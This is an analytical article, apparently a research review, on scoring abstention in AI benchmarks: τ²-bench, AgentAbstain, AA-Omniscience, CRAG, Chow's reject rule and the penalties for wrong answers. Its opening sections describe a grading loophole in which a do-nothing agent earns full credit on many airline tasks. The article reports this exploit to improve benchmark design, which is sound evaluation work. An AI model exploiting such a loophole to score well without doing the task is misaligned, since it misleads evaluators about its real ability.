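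Sierra has since released a successor, τ²-bench. Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* describes an audit of the simulated customers, including those in the airline and retail tasks. The audit led to fixes for problems such as conversations that ended too early, but those fixes don't address the grading. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), a March 2026 release changed some of the grading. For 112 retail tasks, it added a step in which a language model checks statements about the conversation, but only 40 of those tasks came with any statements to check. The airline tasks kept the old database and text checks.

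*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited τ²-bench and found that the loophole was still there. In 24 airline tasks, the correct solution changes nothing in the database. One of these requires some text from the agent, but doing nothing earned full marks on the other 23. The airline set has 50 tasks (Im, 2026, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*), so an agent that does nothing would score about 46%. The tasks have changed between versions, so the rise from 38% doesn't necessarily mean that the grading became more lenient.

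Benchmark users can also drop flawed tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the original airline set's 50 tasks. Princeton HAL lists incorrect answer keys, contradictions with the policy, unclear descriptions and outdated dates as reasons for removing tasks, but not passes by a do-nothing agent. Zhang and colleagues' *Veritas* used a stricter filter, keeping only tasks where the grader rejected both a do-nothing run and every slightly wrong solution they tried. This left 89 of the 146 audited airline and banking tasks.

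Dropping every task that a do-nothing agent passes would reduce that agent's score to 0, but the benchmark would then miss errors where an agent makes a change when the task calls for none. In Im's τ²-bench runs, two GPT-4.1 models without extra safeguards made this error in 19.3% of all airline conversations. If about half of the airline tasks call for no change, as in the *Veritas* audit, that is roughly 40% of the conversations where the agents should have left the database alone.

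This choice doesn't arise for most agent benchmarks, because an agent that does nothing doesn't complete the task. Zhang and colleagues also checked 72 tasks from Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, which test work at a computer's command line, and the do-nothing agent failed every one.

### Pairing each impossible task with a possible one

A benchmark can keep its impossible tasks and still give no credit to an agent that never acts. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and decline the other. The two tasks differ in a single detail of the instructions, the data or the available tools. In one task that the agent should decline, a user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a law. The file's data gives the version as 2024, but the official registry lists 2025, and the agent should point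 out the conflict. The paired task has no such conflict.

The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs where the agent gets both tasks right. The table compares it with the ordinary score, which counts every task separately.

| | Tasks to carry out | Tasks to decline | All tasks | Paired accuracy |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Always declines | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always acts, without mistakes | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
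| Declines half the tasks at random, otherwise makes no mistakes | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 63% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 78% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 78% | 59.5% |

Pairing the tasks is not enough to defeat the abstain-all baseline, which still scores 50% if each task counts separately. It drops to 0 because the benchmark requires both halves of a pair. (Accuracy on just the tasks to decline would give it 100%, a problem that AbstentionBench's recall metric shares.)

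Abstain-all is then too easy to beat, so random declining is the better comparison. An agent that declines with probability q, regardless of the task, gets both halves of a pair right with probability at most q(1 − q), which peaks at 25% when q = 0.5. All 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested scored above that, with paired accuracies from 33.0% to 59.5%. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

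Paired accuracy is at least the sum of the two separate accuracies minus 100 points. This minimum equals twice the agent's margin over abstain-all when every task is scored separately. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the minimum is 55.9%, close to its actual paired accuracy of 59.5%.

Liu and colleagues also had to decide how to score an agent that stays silent. In 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have declined, it took no forbidden action but never told the user that anything was wrong. τ-bench would give such a run full credit if the task required no text. AgentAbstain counts it as a failure because the user learns nothing from it. The researchers then rescored the results, giving these runs half credit and then full credit. The figures below differ from the main results by a few tenths of a point because the rescoring handled invalid runs slightly differently.

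| | Share of silent runs | Paired accuracy, no credit | Half credit | Full credit |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% | 59.4% | 67.0% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.9% | 59.1% | 61.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2% | 52.6% | 59.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.3% | 40.1% | 51.4% | 62.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.6% | 33.5% | 45.5% | 57.6% |
| An agent that never acts | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |

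Giving half credit for silence barely changes the ranking of the 17 models (the rank correlation with the original order is 0.958). Full credit changes it more (0.809). Claude Opus 4.7 falls from a near tie for first place to fifth because it rarely stops without saying why, so it has little to gain. Kimi K2.5 gains 24 points. An agent that never acts stays at 0 in every column because it fails the other half of each pair. Paired scoring therefore lets a benchmark's designers choose how much credit to give silence without rewarding an agent that does nothing.

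Paired accuracy still depends on more than an agent's ability to tell the two kinds of task apart. Liu and colleagues used a method from signal detection theory to separate that ability from a general tendency to act. They measured the ability as d′, which compares how often an agent declines when it should with how often it declines when it shouldn't. An agent that declines at random has a d′ of 0. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as V3.2 at telling the tasks apart (a d′ of 1.32, compared with 1.27), but it was more inclined to act. Its balance between acting and declining was worse, and paired accuracy fell from 41.4% to 36.9%.

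### Who sets the unanswerable share

The designers of a test decide what share of its questions are unanswerable, and that share determines what abstain-all scores. Choices that look like technical details can change the score. For the SQuAD 2.0 test set, Rajpurkar and colleagues removed the articles for which they had collected no unanswerable questions. If they had kept those articles, as they did in the training data, about 31% of the test questions would have been unanswerable, and abstain-all would have scored about 31 points instead of 48.9.

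In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe a way for test designers to set the share of unanswerable questions, u, directly. They combine the options from several multiple-choice questions about the same passage into one list and ask a model to match each question with its answer. Deleting a correct answer from the list makes its question unanswerable. On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, they deleted the correct answers to two of every five questions, so u is 0.4.

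Eltahir and colleagues report accuracy on the answerable questions separately from how often models answer the unanswerable ones. If the two are combined, with one point for each correct answer and each correct abstention, total scores range from 28% for Qwen2.5-7B to 79% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five of the 11 models, including gpt-oss-120b at 38%, score below the 40% that abstain-all would get. The models had little or no opportunity to reason before answering. If the researchers had deleted one answer per group instead of two, abstain-all would have scored 20%, and all 11 models would have beaten it, provided their accuracy on each kind of question stayed the same.

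A test needs many unanswerable questions to measure how well a system handles them, even if users seldom ask any. Gemma 3 27B, another model in that study, got 62.6% of the answerable questions right and declined only 7.8% of the unanswerable ones. When 40% of the questions are unanswerable (u = 0.4), it scores 41%, just above the 40% for abstain-all. If only 5% of users' questions were unanswerable, the same two rates would give it about 60%, against 5% for abstain-all.

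## Which AI systems beat the baseline on leaderboards that penalise errors?

The abstain-all baseline scores 0 on a test where every question has an answer and wrong answers lose points. In November 2025, only three of the 36 language models on one such leaderboard, AA-Omniscience, scored above 0. A year later the leading models scored far above 0, but how well their lead holds up depends on the size of the penalty.

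### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences. Each question has a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and another asks which error JavaScript gives when a program misuses a particular keyword.

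A question-writing agent built on GPT-5 drew the questions from authoritative sources such as official documentation, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have several answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The designers also tested the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard. A model that gets more of these questions wrong than right may therefore do much better on the questions people usually ask it.

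Models must answer from memory, without a search engine. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct answer earns 1 point, an incorrect one loses 1, and the other two grades earn 0. The score is the total divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100. This is a penalised score with L = 1.

Some replies that offer an answer also score 0, the same as a plain abstention. A reply of 25 when the answer is 24.8 counts as partially correct and scores 0. The grader also treats a reply as not attempted if it admits ignorance and then offers some candidates. In an example from the grading instructions, the question is who proposed a certain thought experiment, and the reply is "I don't know" followed by Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet as possibilities. Ginet is correct, but the reply still gets 0.

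### Scores since November 2025

The best score has risen quickly:

| Date | Version | Leading model | Score |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | ---: |
| November 2025, at launch | 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 |
| Soon after launch | 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 |
| March 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 |
| September 2026 | 1 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
| 1 November 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |

At launch, three models scored above 0: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score equivalent to about 290 more right answers than wrong ones out of 6,000 questions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. They add that no model came close to doing so, since even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro later became the fourth of 40 models to score above 0, according to The Decoder's *Gemini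 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

By March 2026, Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard had results for about 250 entries, many of them the same model at different settings. It listed each entry's accuracy and its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all replies not graded correct. The numbers of right and wrong answers can be calculated from these two figures. Only 16 entries had more right answers than wrong ones, so a system that never answered would have ranked 17th, ahead of more than 230 entries. Many of those entries were small or old models, so the count is weak evidence about the best models available at the time.

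Version 1.1, which followed in October, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped the 600 questions it had made public and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, and scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. Entries that scored barely above 0 in March would probably score below 0 on the new version.

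The leading models score well above the abstain-all baseline. On 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had scored 43 on the old version in September, so its score rose by three points on the new question set, while most models' scores fell.

### Knowing more and declining more

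A model can raise its score by getting more questions right or by declining more of those it would get wrong. In the March 2026 figures, Gemini 3 Pro, at its high setting, scored 16 and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33. The whole improvement came from fewer wrong answers, which fell by 1,067, from 2,406 to 1,339. Right answers also fell, by 39, from 3,354 to 3,315.

The same model can score above or below the baseline depending on its settings. Claude 4 Sonnet without extended reasoning had 1,346 right answers and 1,900 wrong ones, for a score of −9.2. With reasoning turned on, it had six fewer right answers (1,340) but also far fewer wrong ones (1,329), which raised its score to 0.2, above the baseline.

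More reasoning can also lower a score. At medium effort, GPT-5.2 had 2,264 right answers and 2,263 wrong ones, so it beat a system that never answers by one question. At its highest effort setting, it had 2,628 right and 2,688 wrong, for a score of −1.0. The extra effort added 364 right answers and 425 wrong ones, a success rate of about 46%, which is below the 50% needed to break even with a penalty of 1.

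Accuracy is a poor guide to which models beat the baseline. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had the eighth-highest accuracy on the list, 45.5%, but scored −3.6, while Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning scored above 0 with an accuracy of 22.3%. Models that abstain often can also fall below the baseline. Claude 4.5 Haiku without reasoning gave a right or wrong answer to only 35% of the questions, but 1,280 of those answers were wrong and 820 were right, so it scored −7.7.

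The highest accuracy on the original 6,000 questions also rose from 56% in March to 67% by September. Claude Fable 5.1 scored the 67% on Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard.

### What a penalty of 1 conceals

Jackson and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong answer equal to the reward for a right one. This is a natural default, but a wrong answer about a drug dose can do far more harm than a right one does good. A model's break-even penalty is its number of right answers divided by its number of wrong ones. Any harsher penalty would put the model below the baseline.

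For Gemini 4 Carbon, we can estimate it from the score of 54 and the hallucination rate of 11%. If c is the share of questions it got right, the share it got wrong is 0.11 × (1 − c), and the difference between the two is 0.54:

c − 0.11(1 − c) = 0.54, so c = 0.65 / 1.11 = 0.586.

The model got about 58.6% of the questions right and 4.6% wrong, which gives a break-even penalty of about 13. The published figures are rounded, so the true value could be from about 12 to 14.

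Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, at 68%. Its score is 46, so it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong. Its break-even penalty is about 3.1, roughly a quarter of Carbon's. The leaderboard's top three accuracy figures imply that the Claude Opus 5.5 setting that scored 48 got no more than about 66% of the questions right, so its break-even penalty is at least 3.5.

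The next table shows what Carbon and Fable 5.1 would score if they gave the same replies under other penalties.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 | Abstain-all |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 0 | 59 | 68 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 57 | 0 |
| 1 (the leaderboard's rule) | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 | 0 |

Fable leads Carbon by nine points when there is no penalty for errors. The two score about the same at a penalty of 0.5, and at a penalty of 3, Fable scores about the same as a system that never answers. Fable gets more questions right, so someone who checks every answer anyway might reasonably prefer it, but someone who acts on the answers unchecked has good reason to prefer Carbon.

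Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, might do even better under heavy penalties. Its hallucination rate is 4%, the lowest on the list, but it isn't among the top three by score. If it got more than about 35% of the questions right, its break-even penalty is higher than Carbon's, and it would overtake Carbon at some penalty above 1.

In March, even the best models beat the abstain-all baseline by only a small margin. The counts below come from applying different penalties to the replies of the roughly 250 entries then on the leaderboard.

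| Penalty | Entries that beat never answering |
| ---: | ---: |
| 0.5 | 53 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only entry that still beats the baseline at a penalty of 2, with a break-even penalty of about 2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its maximum setting is next, at about 1.4. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Sonnet 4.6 on the leaderboard, 16 to 12, but had a slightly lower break-even penalty because it gave many more answers, both correct and incorrect.

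Jackson and colleagues treat the baseline's fourth place as a limitation of their metric, and suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to 0.5. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of 0. The smaller penalty would have put 37 more entries above the baseline in March with the same replies (see table). It would also lower the threshold for answering from a 50% chance of being right to 33%, which would encourage more guessing. Moving the baseline down the ranking doesn't seem worth the extra guessing, especially now that the best models beat it easily under the present rule.

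(The company's overall Intelligence Index doesn't use this score. It counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, and a system that never answered would earn a third of the credit available for this benchmark.)

### Two earlier designs

Researchers scored models this way before AA-Omniscience. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022), Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues proposed a score called effective reliability for models that answer questions about images. An answer that agrees with at least some of the human annotators keeps its usual accuracy score, which can be partial. An abstention gets 0, and an answer that agrees with none of the annotators loses c points. They set c to 1, 10 and 100.

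Those penalties are severe for a model that always answers. The best models in the study had an accuracy of just over 70%. Suppose such a model has an average accuracy of 0.7, and a fifth of its answers match no annotator. It would score 0.5 with a penalty of 1, −1.3 with a penalty of 10 and −19.3 with a penalty of 100, so it would beat the baseline only with a penalty of 1.

Abstaining can bring a model's score back above 0, but at a penalty of 100 an answer is worth giving only if it has about a 99% chance of being right. When Whitehead and colleagues used the models' own confidence to decide which questions to answer, the models could answer fewer than 8% of them while keeping the error rate to 1%. Training a separate component to predict whether an answer was correct more than doubled that share at the same error rate.

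Meta's CRAG benchmark, which Yang, Sun and colleagues introduced in *CRAG* (2024), tests systems that look up information before they answer. It has 4,409 questions. A correct answer earns 1 point, a missing answer 0 and a wrong one −1. (Human graders can also give half a point for an answer with minor flaws.) GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B both beat the baseline, with and without search results:

| | Correct | Wrong | Score | Break-even penalty |
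| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 33.5% | 13.5% | 20 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with web and database search | 43.6% | 30.1% | 13 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 70B alone | 32.3% | 28.9% | 3 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3 70B with web and database search | 40.6% | 31.6% | 9 | 1.3 |

Search lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score even though it made the model more accurate. With search results, the model abstained much less, so its correct answers rose by about 10 percentage points and its wrong answers by nearly 17. At a penalty of 2, it would score above 0 without search and well below 0 with it. For Llama 3, which made many errors even without search, search added more correct answers than wrong ones.

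The 2024 KDD Cup, a public contest, also used CRAG. A team from Peking University won all three tasks with scores of 28.4%, 42.7% and 47.8%, the highest coming on the task that gave systems the most material to search. Meta's 2025 contest used a successor, CRAG-MM, which asks questions about images. On that benchmark, simple search-based systems scored 32% on single questions and 43% on conversations, and commercial products scored about the same, at 32% and 45%. All of these results are well above 0, the score for never answering, but systems with very different error rates can score 32% when the penalty is 1. A system with 40% right and 8% wrong would fall to 0 at a penalty of 5, and one with 60% right and 28% wrong would fall to 0 at about 2.1.

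### Nobody told the models the penalty

AA-Omniscience's prompt instructs a model to be clear if it doesn't know the answer, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The prompt ranks an abstention above an error but doesn't specify the penalty for an error. A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer if the penalty is 1 and abstain if it is 3. The prompt is consistent with both penalties, so a model could follow it sensibly and still lose points by abstaining too often or too rarely.

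A score below 0 therefore shows that a model gave more wrong answers than right ones, but not that it was unable to do better. If it had known the penalty, it might have withheld its least certain answers, and it could have scored 0 by declining every question. The scores for other penalties have the same limitation, because they are calculated as if the model would give the same answers whatever the penalty. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, would score −130 at a penalty of 9 only if it ignored the heavier penalty. Finding out whether models do ignore it requires experiments that state the penalty in the prompt.

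Developers can also adjust a system to suit the penalty. Whitehead and colleagues chose a separate confidence cutoff for each penalty, and the teams in Meta's contests knew the scoring rule when they designed their entries. Their scores reflect that tuning, whereas Artificial Analysis gives every model the same general instruction. A model that scores −5 on AA-Omniscience might beat the baseline in a product whose developers set a suitable cutoff, if its confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

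## Can refusing every question be the right policy?

Refusing every question can be the right policy if the penalty for wrong answers is high enough and the system can't identify the questions it is likely to get right. This can be true even for a model that would get a third of the questions right.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −L, and an abstention scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − L(1 − p) on average. This equals (1 + L)(p − t), where t = L/(1 + L), so a system should answer when p is above t and abstain when p is below it.

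The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which studied pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) describes a version of Chow's rule that assigns a loss to each error and each rejection. The system should reject an input when the expected loss from classifying it is higher than the loss from rejecting it. If the loss for an error is 1, the rejection loss that matches our penalty is 1/(1 + L), or 0.25 for L = 3. The system then answers if its chance of being wrong is below 25%, meaning its chance of being right is above 75%.

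A system that follows this rule never does worse than abstain-all in expectation, provided its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that it gets 90% of the questions right where it gives itself a 90% chance, and likewise for every other probability. Each declined question adds 0 to the expected score. Each answered question has p above t, so it adds (1 + L)(p − t), which is positive. The total therefore can't be negative, and it is 0 only if the system answers nothing. If p isn't above t for any question, no answer has a positive expected score, and refusing everything is optimal.

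Suppose a calibrated model faces 100 questions and would get 35 right if it answered them all. Its confidence is 90% on 20 of them, 50% on 30 and 4% on the other 50. The last three columns give the expected points from answering each group.

| Chance of being right | Questions | Expected right answers | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 12 |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 16 | 12 | −6 |
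| 50% | 30 | 15 | 0 | −30 | −165 |
| 4% | 50 | 2 | −46 | −142 | −574 |

With L = 3 the model should answer only the first group. With L = 12 it should refuse all 100 questions, although it would get 35 of them right.

Calibration alone doesn't make a system useful. Another model might also get 35 questions right but assign the same 35% confidence to every answer, right or wrong. It is perfectly calibrated too, but with L = 3 it should refuse every question, while the first model has an expected score of 12 points.

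The proof fails if the system is overconfident. If the first model were right on only 60% of the questions where its stated confidence is 90%, answering those 20 would score 12 − 24 = −12 with L = 3. Underconfidence can't push the expected score below 0. An underconfident system declines some questions it should have answered, but the answers it gives are right more often than its stated confidence implies.

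Calibration can also hold on one set of questions and fail on another. Terven and colleagues trained a component to decide which of a model's answers to release, and calibrated it on TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions. On new TriviaQA questions, it released more answers than a simpler confidence filter (30.9% against 20.2%), and fewer of them were wrong (14.5% against 23.0%). But on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, it scored below a system that always abstains. Moon found the same problem with a rule calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, which includes questions about obscure subjects. With t = 0.75, the rule answered 29% of the questions and did worse than never answering. When calibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the rule was too cautious, which is the safer mistake here.

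In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn against using Chow's rule with confidence scores estimated from data, which includes nearly all real scores. They prefer to set the threshold using the system's measured rates of correct and incorrect predictions. This helps if the scores are distorted, but those rates can also change when the questions change.

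### Knowledge and selection

A model that would get 35 of 100 questions right can score anywhere from far below the baseline to well above it, depending on which questions it answers. The table uses L = 3.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Right answers withheld | Score |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Answers everything | 35 | 65 | 0 | −160 |
| Answers 40 at random (on average) | 14 | 26 | 21 | −64 |
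| Answers 40, with 30 right | 30 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Answers 30, with 27 right | 27 | 3 | 8 | 18 |
| Answers only the 35 it would get right | 35 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 35 | 0 |

Each score equals 35, the maximum the model's knowledge allows, minus 1 for each right answer withheld and 3 for each wrong answer given. In the fourth row, that is 35 − 8 − 9 = 18. How many points the model loses depends on which questions it answers.

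A more knowledgeable model can lose to the abstain-all baseline while a less knowledgeable one beats it. A model that would get 60 questions right if it answered everything might answer 80, getting 58 right and 22 wrong. With a three-point penalty per error, it scores 58 − (3 × 22) = −8. A model that knows only ten answers and gives only those scores 10. Comparison with the baseline therefore tests how well a model chooses which questions to answer as much as what it knows. Heavier penalties give that choice more weight, because each error loses more points while the maximum score stays the same.

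Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA twice, which lets us separate knowing the answers from choosing which questions to answer. In the run with no scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 points per hundred questions with L = 1 and o4-mini about −56, a gap about as wide as in OpenAI's results. When the prompt told them to make their best guess every time, they got 21.8% and 20.2% right, so they knew about the same amount, and nearly all of the 51-point gap came from how they chose which questions to answer.

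GPT-5-mini selected which questions to answer fairly well, and got 43% of them right. When it had to guess, it answered about 62 more questions per hundred and got only about 6 more right, a success rate of roughly 9% on the additional questions. It still scored below the abstain-all baseline in the first run, because 43% is below the 50% accuracy that L = 1 requires.

A system that chooses carefully which questions to answer may still earn only a small part of the available points. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, letting them answer only when their calibrated confidence passed a threshold. This earned 39% of the largest possible margin over the baseline at t = 0.5 and about 10% at t = 0.75. Moon calibrated the confidence scores on the same questions used in the tests.

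### What a negative score can mean

A system may score below 0 because it is overconfident, knows little, or was never told the scoring rule, or for more than one of these reasons. All 12 of Moon's models scored below 0 at t = 0.75, although some abstained much more often than others. The OLMo 3 versions abstained on 48% to 70% of the questions, and the Tulu 3 versions on only 5% or 6%. When they had to answer every question, the 12 models got between 35% and 61% right. Moon concludes that a negative score alone can't separate "not knowing from deciding badly".

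Forcing the model to answer every question measures its knowledge. If its accuracy is then above t, it could have beaten the baseline by answering everything, so its negative score must come from choosing poorly which questions to answer. If it gets only 5 of 100 questions right, it can't score more than 5, and with L = 3 two mistakes are enough to put it below 0. It could still match the baseline by declining every question.

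To test for overconfidence, an evaluator can ask the model how likely each answer is to be right and compare its replies with the results, or apply Chow's rule to those probabilities and rescore the test. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rescored Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this way. They told the models the penalty, adjusted the scores for its size, and averaged them over penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-nano scored −0.688 with its own decisions about when to answer and −0.004 with the rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved only from −0.775 to −0.462.

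The improvement measures what a model lost by not acting on its stated confidence. Any remaining score below 0 is a sign of overconfidence, because a calibrated model that follows the rule can't have a negative expected score. Almost all of GPT-5-nano's shortfall came from its decisions, while more than half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's came from overconfidence. But GPT-5-nano's rescored result isn't much of an achievement. Its average stated confidence was 51% and the rule required at least 91%, so it presumably got close to 0 by declining nearly everything. Wang and colleagues caution that the confidence a model states may differ from the confidence it acts on.

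Another approach is to estimate the confidence threshold a model already uses. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does this by fitting a curve that predicts abstention from the model's confidence and the question's difficulty. If the curve implied that a model starts answering at 40% confidence when the best threshold under the scoring rule is 75%, the model would be answering too readily, even if its confidence were perfectly calibrated.

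That model might not know that the rule calls for 75%. The evaluator can check by adding the rule to the prompt and running the test again. Kalai and colleagues did this on SimpleQA, and with L = 1 Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. If a model's score goes from negative to positive, the original result was at least partly due to the missing rule. If it stays negative, the forced answers and stated probabilities can help explain why.

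### Nobody wants a system that never answers

An obvious objection to the baseline is that a system that never answers is useless. Hendrickx and colleagues call a system inadequate in practice if it answers almost everything but inaccurately, or if it answers accurately but hardly ever.

The abstain-all baseline represents what happens without the system, when people ask a colleague, search for the answer themselves or do without one. Medical researchers similarly compare a diagnostic test with treating nobody. If L reflects the harm that errors actually cause, a score below 0 means that users would be better off without the system, or at least without the answers it currently gives.

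The objection is right that abstaining has a cost. Asking a colleague takes up two people's time, and a question may be urgent. A benchmark can allow for this by deducting d points for each abstention. The baseline then scores −d per question, and answering is better when p − L(1 − p) is above −d, or

p > (L − d) / (1 + L).

The general formula for classifiers that Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, derived gives the same threshold. With L = 3 and d = 0.5, it falls from 0.75 to 0.625. Here are the policies from the 100-question example again, with that cost included:

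| Policy | Score, d = 0 | Score, d = 0.5 | Margin over abstain-all, d = 0.5 |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Answers everything | −160 | −160 | −110 |
| Answers 40, with 30 right | 0 | −30 | 20 |
| Answers 30, with 27 right | 18 | −17 | 33 |
| Answers only the 35 it would get right | 35 | 2.5 | 52.5 |
| Never answers | 0 | −50 | 0 |

The system with 30 right answers out of 40 used to tie with the baseline and now beats it by 20 points, half a point for every question it answers. Its break-even penalty for errors rises from 3 to 5, and the general formula becomes d + (1 + d) × right answers / wrong answers. A negative score no longer means that a system lost to the baseline, because the baseline is negative too. The system that answers everything still loses by a wide margin, so penalizing abstentions doesn't make indiscriminate guessing beat the baseline unless the abstention penalty is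 large. If d is as high as L, an abstention loses as many points as an error, and the system should always answer.

The right value of d depends on the alternative. Suppose the user has to get an answer somewhere, and the alternative is right with probability q but takes time worth k points. It scores q − L(1 − q) − k on average. The system should answer if it can expect to score more than that, which happens when

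p > q − k / (1 + L).

The system should answer if it is more likely to be right than the alternative, after allowing for the time saved. With L = 3 and k = 0.3, a web search that is right 70% of the time scores −0.5, which is the same as setting d = 0.5. If the alternative is a colleague who is right 95% of the time, abstaining scores +0.5 and the threshold for answering rises to 0.875. A realistic value for abstention can therefore make the baseline easier or harder to beat. A system for hospital staff should abstain more when a specialist is down the corridor than when none is available.

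### Choosing the penalty

L is the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one, both measured against getting no answer. If a right answer from a help-desk tool saves an employee 10 minutes and a wrong one wastes 30, L is 3. If the employee spots two thirds of the errors immediately, a wrong answer wastes 10 minutes on average, and L falls to 1.

The calculation is harder if the costs aren't all in minutes. Franc and colleagues point out that errors and rejections may have costs in different physical units, and Hu notes that the cost of a rejection is generally unknown even when the application suggests a cost for errors. A designer can avoid comparing the two costs by setting a maximum error rate for the answers given and having the system answer as many questions as it can within that limit, or by setting a minimum coverage and minimising the error rate. Franc and colleagues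 proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which refuses a question when its risk of error is above a cutoff. A minimum coverage rules out abstain-all by definition, but under a maximum error rate, a system still has to refuse every question if it can't meet the limit on any group of them.

Even a carefully chosen L won't suit everyone who reads a benchmark. For someone playing a pub quiz, with L = 0.2, the system with 30 right out of 40 scores 28 and the one with 27 right out of 30 scores 26.4. With L = 3 they score 0 and 18. For someone whose errors have serious consequences, with L = 12, they score −90 and −9, and neither is worth using unless it becomes more selective. A leaderboard with L = 1 would mislead that person, because it would give the systems 20 and 24 and put both above the baseline.

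Some comparisons don't depend on the penalty. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) identifies cases where one system outperforms another whatever the exact penalties for errors and rejections, as long as a rejection is never penalised more than an error. For the penalised score, this happens when one system has at least as many right answers as the other and no more wrong ones. The comparison with abstain-all almost always depends on the penalty, because any system that gives both right and wrong answers has a break-even penalty above which it scores lower than abstain-all.

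Stakes also vary from question to question. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a false capacity limit for an elevator. A system could use a higher confidence threshold for the elevator question. Hendrickx and colleagues describe classifiers that use several thresholds, for instance because some kinds of mistake are worse than others. A benchmark can state the penalty alongside each question, but as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, real users rarely say how confident they need a system to be, so the system has to work out the stakes from the question.

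## Does stating the penalty, or training on it, lift a model above the baseline?

Telling a model the penalty usually raises its score, but not always above the score of a system that never answers. When Kalai and colleagues told four leading models the scoring rule, all four beat the abstain-all baseline at a penalty of 1 but scored below it at penalties of 3 and 9. Training with a penalty can raise a model above the baseline at higher penalties, but it can also produce a model that never answers.

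### Four leading models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. SimpleQA suits this test because its designers graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and wanted models to skip questions when they weren't confident of the answer (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*).

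Each model took the test with no scoring rule in the prompt, and again with rules for penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The rules expressed the penalty as a reward for abstaining. For a penalty of 3, the prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being correct was below 75%, and said that an abstention would count as 75% correct. The researchers also ran every condition with their consistency check, in which a model responds twice and abstains if the responses disagree. (For a penalty of 0, the prompt told models never to abstain, so the check picked the better of the two responses instead.)

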